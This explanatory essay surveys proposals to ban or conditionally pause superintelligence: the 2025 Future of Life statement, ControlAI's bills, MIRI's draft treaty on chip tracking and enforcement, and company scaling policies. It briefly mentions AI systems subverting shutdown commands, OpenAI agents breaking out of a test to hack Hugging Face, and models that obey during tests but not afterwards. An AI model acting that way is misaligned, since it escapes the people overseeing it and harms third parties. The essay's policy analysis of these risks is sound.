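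Bengio's demand and MIRI's are closely linked. Barnett says limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the research, because inspectors cannot learn anything about an AI from interviews or employment records. Governments would have to monitor inference instead. Banning automated research before AI could do it would make that monitoring unnecessary. But the ban might also stop companies from using AI to make later systems safer, as OpenAI and Anthropic have hoped to do. MIRI's researchers call relying on that plan an irresponsible gamble, and share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that an AI able to do this safety work would itself be dangerous.

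## Bans defined by capability: the 2025 superintelligence statement

Most of the limits described so far are process-based, meaning they apply to something a company does, such as training a model above a certain size, running it or publishing a method. An inspector can check them while the work is going on. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on a result, superintelligence, without listing the steps that lead to it. Under a capability-based ban like this, a company may train models of any size as long as none has the forbidden ability.

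A capability-based ban copes better with changing methods than a compute cap does. Under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, models can still get stronger every year as methods improve, and companies can still make gains through inference. A ban on superintelligence covers every route to it, including those nobody has thought of yet, but it gives inspectors nothing to measure.

### The statement and its signatories

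In a one-sentence statement, the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

In a short introduction above the statement, the institute acknowledged that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then noted that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. It listed fears ranging from people becoming economically useless, to lost civil liberties and threats to national security, to human extinction. It wanted to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that they would know how many others agreed.

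That paragraph also defines superintelligence in terms of "essentially all" cognitive tasks, which the press release by Hardin loosened to "most". A law that used the press release's definition would ban a good deal more than one that used the statement's.

The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The signatories had different concerns. In Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from late 2025, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw losing control of AI as a threat to national security, that Bannon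 worried American workers would come to depend on handouts, and that religious leaders worried superintelligence would harm human dignity.

The statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it soon after its launch. The Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000, and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026 the count was 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

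### What the statement leaves open

The institute did not say who should impose the prohibition, whom it should bind, how anyone would enforce it or when it should begin. It also did not say whether companies could go on training frontier models in the meantime. That depends on whether "development" means a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence or any work that brings superintelligence closer.

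A company's description of its own work is a poor test of whether the ban covers it. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, opens by quoting Sam Altman's description of OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". If a regulator took that literally, the ban would cover everything OpenAI does. But OpenAI could escape the ban by describing itself differently, and a competitor that did the same work without saying so would never be covered.

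### Banning something before it exists

Nobody can test what an AI system can do until it exists. This is a minor problem for most products. A drug company, for example, can make a pill and test it before asking to sell it, and the pill harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory. But many people who want superintelligence banned think it would be dangerous from the moment it ran. If so, testing for superintelligence would come too late, and a regulator would have to forecast which projects will produce it or prohibit something measurable instead.

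Forecasting the danger of a frightening technology before testing it has worked at least once. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, recalled in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculation, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead with the first test. Browne's point was that AI scientists have made no such reassuring calculation about superintelligence. A regulator would not have one either.

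The closest available measurement may come from a paper by Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks and others that defines AGI and scores models against it. Tegmark said in the debate that GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. If each generation gained another 30 points, GPT-6 would reach 87 per cent and GPT-7 would pass 100. Dean Ball, the policy analyst arguing against him, predicted that a ban would work in much this way, with officials allowing GPT-6 and deciding that GPT-7 was too frightening to build. By September 2026 OpenAI already had a GPT-6 model, so the next generation would be the one banned. This forecast would rest on two scores, and it concerns AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

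Training compute is the proxy that campaigners have worked out in most detail. Nobody has to define superintelligence to enforce MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, but the cap still depends on MIRI's guess about at what size a training run could become dangerous.

Lawmakers can also ban a list of specific abilities, including some that a system might show well before it became superintelligent. For example, an AI might be able to get round shutdown commands without being smarter than people, and much of what people fear is an AI they cannot shut down. Testers can look for such abilities while a system is still weak enough to control. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar takes this approach. MeriTalk reports that it would ban systems able to subvert shutdown commands as well as those that surpass human intelligence.

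A ban that lawmakers present as being about superintelligence could require changes to models that companies are using now if it also lists precursors. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents already showed this ability in the summer of 2026, when they broke out of a test and hacked into the machine learning firm Hugging Face.

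Tegmark preferred licensing and argued that a law need not define superintelligence. Lawmakers would name harms society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. A company would have to persuade independent experts that its system would not cause them. He compared this to the regulation of medicines. A rule against drugs that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would miss a drug that left them without kidneys, so regulators ask for evidence on side effects in general.

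Ball replied that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. American aviation officials check that a plane's turbines and many other parts meet technical standards, which engineers wrote after long experience. They don't demand proof that the plane will never crash. Ball expected similar standards for AI to take a decade or more to develop. He also thought other interests would capture a licensing body. He predicted that none of the US Supreme Court's justices would vote yes if a law asked them only whether a new model was likely to take over the world. But a panel that included union representatives and also considered jobs, he said, might block a model that did a lot of good. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

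Tegmark's examples would stop a project at different points. A drug company needs permission to sell a medicine it has already made, whereas a nuclear company, as Tegmark described the law, must show before it starts building that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Only the nuclear rule resembles a ban on development. It works because engineers can calculate a good deal about a reactor from its design, but AI developers cannot yet do that for an untrained model. Ball remarked in his closing statement that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. That seems fair, because under a licensing system a company can go ahead as soon as it satisfies the experts, even if most scientists and most of the public still object.

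### Two signatories, two readings

Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 letter, which he considered a call for prior restraint on all further frontier models. He signed the 2025 statement because he read it as much narrower. It asked people not to take actions with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. He expected that no reasonable version of that rule would pause AI development or affect it much for the next few years.

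He based that expectation on what his opponents believed. The statement's loudest critics were sure that superintelligence would not arrive within a few years, so by their own forecast the ban would hardly affect them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter even though he did not expect even AGI soon. Mowshowitz's reply to Krishnan is good, but it works only against people who share Krishnan's forecast.

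Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also signed, though he would have written a different statement. He and Yudkowsky think that preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping AI research and development, so a signatory who shares their view can read the statement as a demand to halt now.

Suppose a government adopted Mowshowitz's principle and defined a "substantial" chance as one in a hundred. A company applies to train its next model. One official puts the chance that the model will be superintelligent at one in a thousand and approves the run. Another thinks nobody can honestly put the chance below one in fifty, and refuses. Both are applying the principle correctly, but they disagree about AI, and nothing in the statement can settle that disagreement.

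The interpretation that the statement would not affect current models also becomes harder to defend as people expect superintelligence sooner. In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams. If the heads of the laboratories believe this about their own next models, Mowshowitz's principle would already cover those models.

At least one British supporter has leaned towards the broader reading. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt summarised the statement in February 2026 as a request that work "should be paused" until the conditions were met. The introduction to his article contains a broader demand, for a pause on the world's most advanced AI models, which the Future of Life Institute had not mentioned.

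### Objections and replies

Ball mainly objected that a statute would have to define superintelligence, which he called a "nebulous" concept, and that lawmakers would probably define it in a way that banned things people want. He described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any human, and speeds up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the risks Tegmark feared. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, claimed that a ban would stop all improvement of AI models. That follows only if officials treat every improvement as a step towards superintelligence, which is roughly Soares's position but not Mowshowitz's.

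Tegmark answered that the vagueness was deliberate. He argued that people had rightly called for an end to child labour before defining "child" or "labour", and that experts could work out the details once there was political will. The blogger Scott Alexander also defended vague statements of values, arguing that people can write specific plans once they know that others care. Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He is right, because an argument over whether the age limit should be fourteen or sixteen leaves most cases clear, whereas no clear case of superintelligence exists yet. But his objection applies to drafting a law from the statement as it stands, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed it, had already said that it wasn't a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

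Other critics argued that nobody would enforce the ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the statement a repeat of the 2023 letter, which the laboratories ignored and governments did nothing to enforce. Raus would rather apply existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft to AI. Ball also prefers to begin with lawsuits and existing law, but conceded that they do not work for the worst cases. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that caused a hundred trillion dollars in damage, the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for it, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue.

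Ball also argued that the ban would lead to a world authority. In his view, researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by pure thought, so someone would have to build at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. Under the ban, only a specially approved group could do this, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps as part of a global cartel of governments. The Marketing AI Institute quoted his first reaction to the statement, that this sounded like "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". When asked in the debate for his own nightmare, Ball named tyranny rather than losing a race with China.

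Mowshowitz objected that Ball and Krishnan had left people only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or giving a global organisation unchecked power. Another commentator, Simeon, noted that countries ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power in this way. Ball's argument is a stronger objection to lifting the ban than to imposing it. To prevent superintelligence, governments need inspectors and customs officers. They need a laboratory only if they intend to lift the ban one day and want evidence first. This may be why Ball said he could have lived with a statement that superintelligence should never exist.

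*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), a reply to Miotti, objects to what people would lose under a ban. Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but other people could use the same AI to design a vaccine against it, perhaps one that worked against all such viruses. A ban on AI that could design the virus would also prevent people from using such AI to design the vaccine.

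Supporters reply that people can have the benefits without superintelligence. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* observes that AI already diagnoses disease and speeds up scientific discovery, and that neither requires a machine that can outthink humanity. Tegmark's favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold far better than any person and can do little else. But the laboratories are mostly building general systems, and one good enough to invent a universal vaccine might be hard to tell apart from the kind Tegmark wants to ban.

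### ControlAI's case for a ban

Miotti supported the statement and has since campaigned for governments to turn it into law. In 2023 he had proposed a treaty with a compute cap and an international agency to adjust the cap. He proposes no cap in his 2026 articles. His article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue, including for defence.

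He published that article in September 2026, after an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace. Miotti argued that slowing down would not reduce the risk of extinction, because companies would still reach superintelligence, only later. This is a little too strong, since delay would help if safety researchers used the time well. In TIME the same month, Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. A government that accepts his view of the danger cannot wait for proof that superintelligence has arrived, because by then it would be too late to stop it.

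Miotti defines superintelligence by its danger, as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity" that no human can control. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the British bill that ControlAI drafted similarly covers systems able to neutralise or subvert the human authorities. The choice of definition changes what a government would have to stop. The table applies three definitions to AlphaFold, the system Ball described, and an imaginary system that is better than everybody at everything but always does as it is told.

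| System | Statement: significantly better than all humans at essentially all tasks | Press release: better than all humans at most tasks | Miotti: outcompetes humanity and nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ball's system | Probably allowed | Probably banned | Allowed |
| Better at everything, but obedient | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

Miotti's definition answers Ball's complaint because it would not ban a system merely for being brilliant at mathematics and law. It would also remove the need for a separate lifting condition, since a system that people could reliably control would not count as superintelligence. However, it is the hardest of the three definitions to apply. Examiners can compare a model's results on set tasks with people's, but they cannot safely test whether it could defeat a government, and a model that obeys during a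 test might not obey afterwards.

Miotti answers Ball by proposing a coalition instead of a global regulator. The United States and its allies would ban superintelligence at home, make agreements with other countries one by one, and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter anyone outside the coalition. The coalition would only stop development and would not build anything itself.

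He would rely on hardware to find violators, as MIRI would. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A large data centre uses as much power as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

These methods can detect a large training run, but they can't distinguish superintelligence from the permitted defence and industrial systems that Miotti wants to keep, which will also need large data centres. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to enter the data centres and apply a rule about size, methods or abilities, so the government would need a process-based rule after all. Miotti also expects the hardware needed to shrink, perhaps within a few years, until monitoring becomes impossible, which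 would leave superintelligence illegal with no way to tell who was building it.

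## Who has to stop: companies, one country or all countries

When only some developers stop, the others catch up. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* roughly estimates that if the United States had paused alone in 2025, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in about six months. If the United States and China had both paused but no one else had, the next developer would probably have needed a couple of years to catch up. These estimates cover only how soon a leader that stops would lose its lead, because nobody knows how far these developers would then have been from superintelligence.

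The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked AI companies to stop. PauseAI wants one country to start and all the others to sign a treaty. MIRI wants the United States and China to stop together, then make sure nobody else carries on.

### Companies first or one country first

The pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", required every leading laboratory to agree. Any company that refused would have gained a lead, and the laboratories could not inspect or punish one another. If they did not pause quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium, but it did not name which governments, so the moratorium might have applied only to American companies.

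PauseAI wants individual governments to act at once, above all the United States or even just California, where almost all the leading companies are. A country can pass a law without negotiating with other countries, and it can inspect companies on its own territory. But PauseAI concedes that no country will hold back for long while its rivals carry on, so the national pause has to last until a treaty replaces it. START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, far longer than a six-month lead would last.

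PauseAI wants leaders to agree the treaty at a summit and every member of the United Nations to sign it. It models its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. To detect violations, PauseAI suggests monitoring electricity use, tracking chips, inspecting data centres and chip factories, tracing payments and rewarding whistleblowers. It does not explain what should happen to a country that breaks the treaty or never signs it.

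Some country would probably refuse to join PauseAI's treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, is among the most widely joined treaties, with 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel still acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea withdrew and acquired them too. If PauseAI's treaty needed every country's signature to take effect, any one government could block it. If it took effect sooner, it would begin as a coalition and need rules for countries that hadn't joined. A treaty among UN members would also leave out Taiwan, which is not a member and makes most of the world's AI chips.

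*A Narrow Path* (2024), the plan from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, also begins with national laws. Countries would then create international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undoing those laws. The plan aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. This is a target for how long the measures should hold, not an expiry date like the six months in the 2023 letter. Governments can judge each measure against it, so a chip-tracking system that would fail after five years is not good enough. MIRI's agreement has no such target, only a review conference every three years.

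### A coalition led by two countries

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of MIRI's technical governance team, published the draft agreement in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with notes on its precedents. They offer it as an example for negotiators to change, and they say many of its numbers are guesses.

An Executive Council governs the coalition. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree before it does anything new. It sets policy, adopts a budget that its members pay for, and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice searches that one country can request of another. MIRI modelled the Council on the IAEA's 35-member board, which oversees nuclear inspections. In the draft, MIRI expects that other powerful countries may join the Council, but its May 2026 summary describes the Council as "initially and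 perhaps ultimately" the two founders.

The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, with separate divisions for tracking chips, checking how owners use them, controlling research, handling intelligence and reviewing models. The Council would appoint its Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. Either founder could veto the body's decisions. The United States and China would also run their own checks through their intelligence services, because neither would trust an international body to catch the other breaking the agreement.

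Any other country could join, but it would have little say. The Council may invite selected members to its discussions, where they can speak but not decide. Amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them. Other members can recommend changes, but the Council need not adopt them. If the United States and China halved the permitted cluster size, India or France would have to obey or withdraw, and a country that withdraws must give up its large AI clusters. MIRI defends the small Council by arguing that a few countries can change the rules quickly. It also admits that permanent members of the UN Security Council and other powerful states will join only if it suits them, and leaves the final membership to negotiation.

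Taiwan would not have to sign. It is outside the NPT but regards itself as bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this in one step, and the draft's appendix sketches six stages. In the first two, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids, and they begin tracking chips. They also exchange annual confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. They then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement comes only in the fourth stage. This order is realistic, since arms control has usually started with small exchanges of information, but MIRI's researchers also argue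 that each year of delay makes the agreement harder to verify, and the early stages would add to that delay.

### Registering the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member must find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building count as such a cluster. The member must give the technical body a register of each cluster's location, chip types and quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. An owner who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so that owners cannot write off chips and secretly repair them.

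Governments could encourage owners to come forward by offering to buy their chips or pay part of their electricity bills. The US government could also take chips through eminent domain, with compensation.

MIRI would register the largest clusters first. The table shows how long a cluster of each size would take to perform 10^24 operations, the agreement's ceiling for a training run, if every chip ran at the H100's rated 990 trillion operations per second. The next column gives MIRI's target date for registering clusters of that size. The last column lists the methods MIRI rates as very useful, leaving out owners' reports, sales records and whistleblowers because foreign inspectors could use those for clusters of every size.

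| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registering | Other useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity data, inspections |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity data, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, black-market monitoring |
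| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Black-market monitoring |

Inspectors would reach a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s or fewer at about the time its training run could finish. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit within hours, but it would be almost impossible to hide, because each H100 uses about as much power as an average American home. MIRI would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose power lines look like a data centre's from space, to check that nobody had turned them into data centres.

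However, the table does not quite match the treaty. Members have 120 days to bring in every covered cluster, but MIRI expects it to take up to two years to find those with 16 to 100 chips. MIRI compares a 16-chip cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. On this schedule, many countries would miss the deadline without meaning to cheat. A longer deadline for small clusters would fix this and add little risk, because 16 chips need two years to reach the limit.

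### Watching how owners use them

Inspectors would work at the declared sites continuously. They would have tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the machines, and check operators' claims about what they were running. MIRI points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has two resident inspectors at each of the country's commercial nuclear plants, and that the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras around the world.

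Fewer people would be needed on site if chips enforced the rules themselves. MIRI cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop hardware that can resist tampering by a capable government, and saw no significant progress towards it in the year after the estimate appeared.

Military and intelligence data centres are hard to inspect because no government wants foreigners inside them. At these sites, the technical body could rely on automated checks, with tighter security and less physical access for foreign inspectors. MIRI concedes that other members might think this unfair. They might also think it unsafe, since a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would probably do it at a military site.

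New chips are easier to track, because only a few factories make the processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors would monitor these factories and the later stages of assembly. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but the technical body would approve purchases of chip-making machines more sparingly. This is because a chip is useful for a few years, while a country that joined, built a chip industry and then left could go on making chips for much longer.

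### Countries that stay out

Only members would be allowed to own or operate large AI clusters, and they would not sell AI chips or the machines for making them to non-members. These rules restrict non-members and make access to the hardware the main reward for joining. Non-members could still rent chips in a member's monitored data centre, though MIRI mentions that the coalition could forbid that too, along with access to AI models.

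This would work well against a country with few chips of its own. A country that already had large clusters and refused to join would be breaking a rule it had never accepted. The coalition could begin with sanctions and visa bans, but the country could keep using its chips until they wore out. MIRI's draft allows the coalition to use force if such a country tries to build superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

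### An undeclared cluster

Suppose a company in a member country other than the United States or China buys 1,000 H100s from smugglers for perhaps $30 million and installs them in a disused factory to train a model beyond the agreement's limit.

Foreign intelligence services would probably not notice the electricity use, because the chips draw only about as much power as a thousand American homes. Satellites might help a little. The distributor's sales records would normally reveal a thousand undeclared chips, but they would not lead to the company if the chips were smuggled. The remaining sources are informants in the smuggling trade and people inside the company. For example, an electrician who wired the building might report it to the technical body, which must then protect the electrician's identity.

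In the simplest case, local police would raid the factory, and the government would move the chips to a declared site and punish the company, with no need for other countries to act. MIRI expects domestic authorities to do much of the enforcement against chip smugglers, helped by undercover agents who pose as buyers or sellers.

If the government does nothing, another member can raise a formal concern. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. In five days the cluster could complete about two-fifths of a run of 10^24 operations. If the explanation is unconvincing, the member that raised the concern can ask for the Council's help and for a challenge inspection. If the Council then finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, demand that the accused country surrender the hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what MIRI calls Protective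 Actions.

A member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or use military force to disable or destroy them. It needs credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, and may use force only as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless the matter is urgent. It must explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

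Under the draft, members would have to assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the company intended. The assumption would not apply if the company had only been running a chatbot on its hidden chips. The company would still have broken the rules on chips, but the case for bombing the factory would be very weak.

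With ten times as many chips, the company would reach 10^24 operations in 28 hours, before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging the concern. MIRI's researchers hope their timetable is fast enough for countries to wait for rulings, but say they may need to shorten it. The low ceiling gives countries some extra time, because the same 10,000 chips would need about 23 days to match the operations used to train GPT-4, which nobody thinks could destroy humanity. By then, though, an inspector would need to know how good the company's algorithms were to judge how dangerous its model was.

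The Council approves inspections and decides whether anyone has broken the agreement, and both founders, China and the United States, must agree to its decisions. As written, these rules would let each founder block a finding against itself. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and on the clause that lets any member take Protective Actions without first asking the Council. The Council reviews such actions afterwards, but a founder that had acted could presumably block a finding against itself there too. The founders would therefore be restrained mainly by fear of each other, although the Council would act something like a court for smaller members.

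### The use of force

MIRI's draft is more cautious about force than Yudkowsky's 2023 article, adding conditions, public explanations and a duty to stop. It still allows for the possibility that a government might bomb a foreign data centre. MIRI's researchers wanted the text to be explicit because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

According to the first version of the notes, gathering chips in a few places makes them easier to "surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence". The revised notes replace this phrase with "surveil and disable if necessary", but both versions of the article itself permit military action to destroy hardware. The May 2026 summary still allows force only in emergencies or after other measures have failed.

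MIRI bases the right to act on self-defence, citing Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article concerns armed attacks, and lawyers have long argued about whether it covers attacks that have not happened yet. A data centre that might one day produce a dangerous model is further from an armed attack than most of the cases they argue about. Only members promise not to retaliate, so a country that had never joined could retaliate without breaking a promise if the coalition bombed one of its factories.

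MIRI's researchers cite as precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases support action against a weaker state but give little guidance on what the United States should do about a secret Chinese project, or China about a secret American one.

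### What the authors do not promise

MIRI's researchers believed in 2025 their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They also list ways it could fail.

Methods for detecting secret violations would not stop a country that broke the agreement openly. A government that decided to build superintelligence would already have the hardware, whereas replacing its chips and factories might take a decade or more if the coalition had destroyed them. MIRI is counting on good monitoring and a willingness to act quickly.

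The register could also be incomplete from the first day. MIRI estimated that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. It thought that no government was running a large secret AI facility in 2025, but that this might change as governments realized what superintelligence would mean for their power.

A country could also leave and keep its clusters in defiance of the draft. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT.

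MIRI's researchers describe stronger safeguards that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the founders could put their most important clusters in third countries, which could confiscate them if one founder withdrew. Any of these would make it possible to stop a founder without a cyberattack or an airstrike. The draft does allow for chips that the Council could disable remotely, but the Council needs both founders to agree, so neither could readily use this against the other. The stronger safeguards would require a government to let its main rival switch off computers that its economy had come to depend on, or let a third country seize them.

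## Stops that begin only on a condition

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict chips and training from the day governments adopted it. Many people who worry about AI do not want that yet, or doubt that any government would agree to it. They would decide now what should trigger a stop, and let development continue until that happens.

The condition might be a test that finds a model dangerous, or a promise by competitors to stop too. Since September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a milder restriction, under which developers would continue only as fast as their safety measures improved.

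### A finding of danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024 and set it out in a paper in March 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

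Under this treaty, crossing the compute threshold leads only to an audit, and a stop begins only if the institutes find a danger. This fits the view of researchers who accept compute as a first filter but not as grounds for a ban. It also makes the treaty easier to sign for a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government expects the institutes to find nothing and the pause never to start.

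Under a conditional treaty, institutes in two countries could test the same model and disagree about whether its risk was acceptable, and the country whose company built it would have the most reason to dispute a bad result. A finding of unacceptable risk may also come too late, because testers need a model to test. A ban on superintelligence could have the same problem. A conditional treaty works best if danger grows gradually and shows up first in models too weak to do much harm.

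The wording of a trigger also affects how early it can be used. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An official would have to show that the catastrophe was both near and large, which is hard to do before the company releases the model.

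Amodei has proposed a lower threshold. In June 2026 he wanted qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency could then block or withdraw any model whose risk was unacceptable, much as American aviation officials must approve an aircraft before it flies. In November he extended the proposal to training and to developers' internal use of their models.

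Anthropic's lobbyists had meanwhile backed a different rule. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, pointed out that the only federal bill they had promoted was an industry draft of October 2026. It would have let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock liked Amodei's essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. Amodei says that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities, and the company could resolve Bullock's doubt by publicly backing a bill that contains them.

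### Promises that companies make to themselves

Companies began writing conditional stops into their own rules in 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains the first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself onto other computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results determine which protections the model needs, and Anthropic promises not to release it until those protections are in place. Other companies wrote similar policies.

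On paper, the stop in Anthropic's policy is one of the clearest anybody has proposed, because the policy specifies in advance both the test that starts it and the protections that end it. But the company runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels, ASL-4, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the protections of the third level. By then its policy contained broad capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

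Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Its promise to stop now depended on its rivals' progress as well as its own tests. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so on a strict reading of the new condition, Anthropic might never have to pause.

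Sam Altman has made a different criticism of such policies. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported him saying in September 2026 that they had concentrated on releasing finished models and that the industry now needed to make development itself safe. OpenAI had begun writing "safety cases", arguments that a system will be safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported that he told the UN Security Council that month that nobody should train a system without a strong case that people would keep control of it.

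A check before training would come early enough to keep a dangerous model from existing. But the company has to base its case on how its last model behaved and on a forecast of how the next will differ. OpenAI writes the case itself, so if it forecast a danger, it would also be the one deciding whether to delay its schedule.

Amodei has made a broader promise. He wrote in November 2026 that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe AI is possible, or of how Amodei would notice if he were wrong.

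### Stopping if the others stop

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both indicated in early 2026 that they would be willing to hold back if others did. Protesters, some of them on hunger strike, have asked AI companies for promises of this kind.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a pause. It wrote that "a meaningful slowdown or pause" would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Days later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

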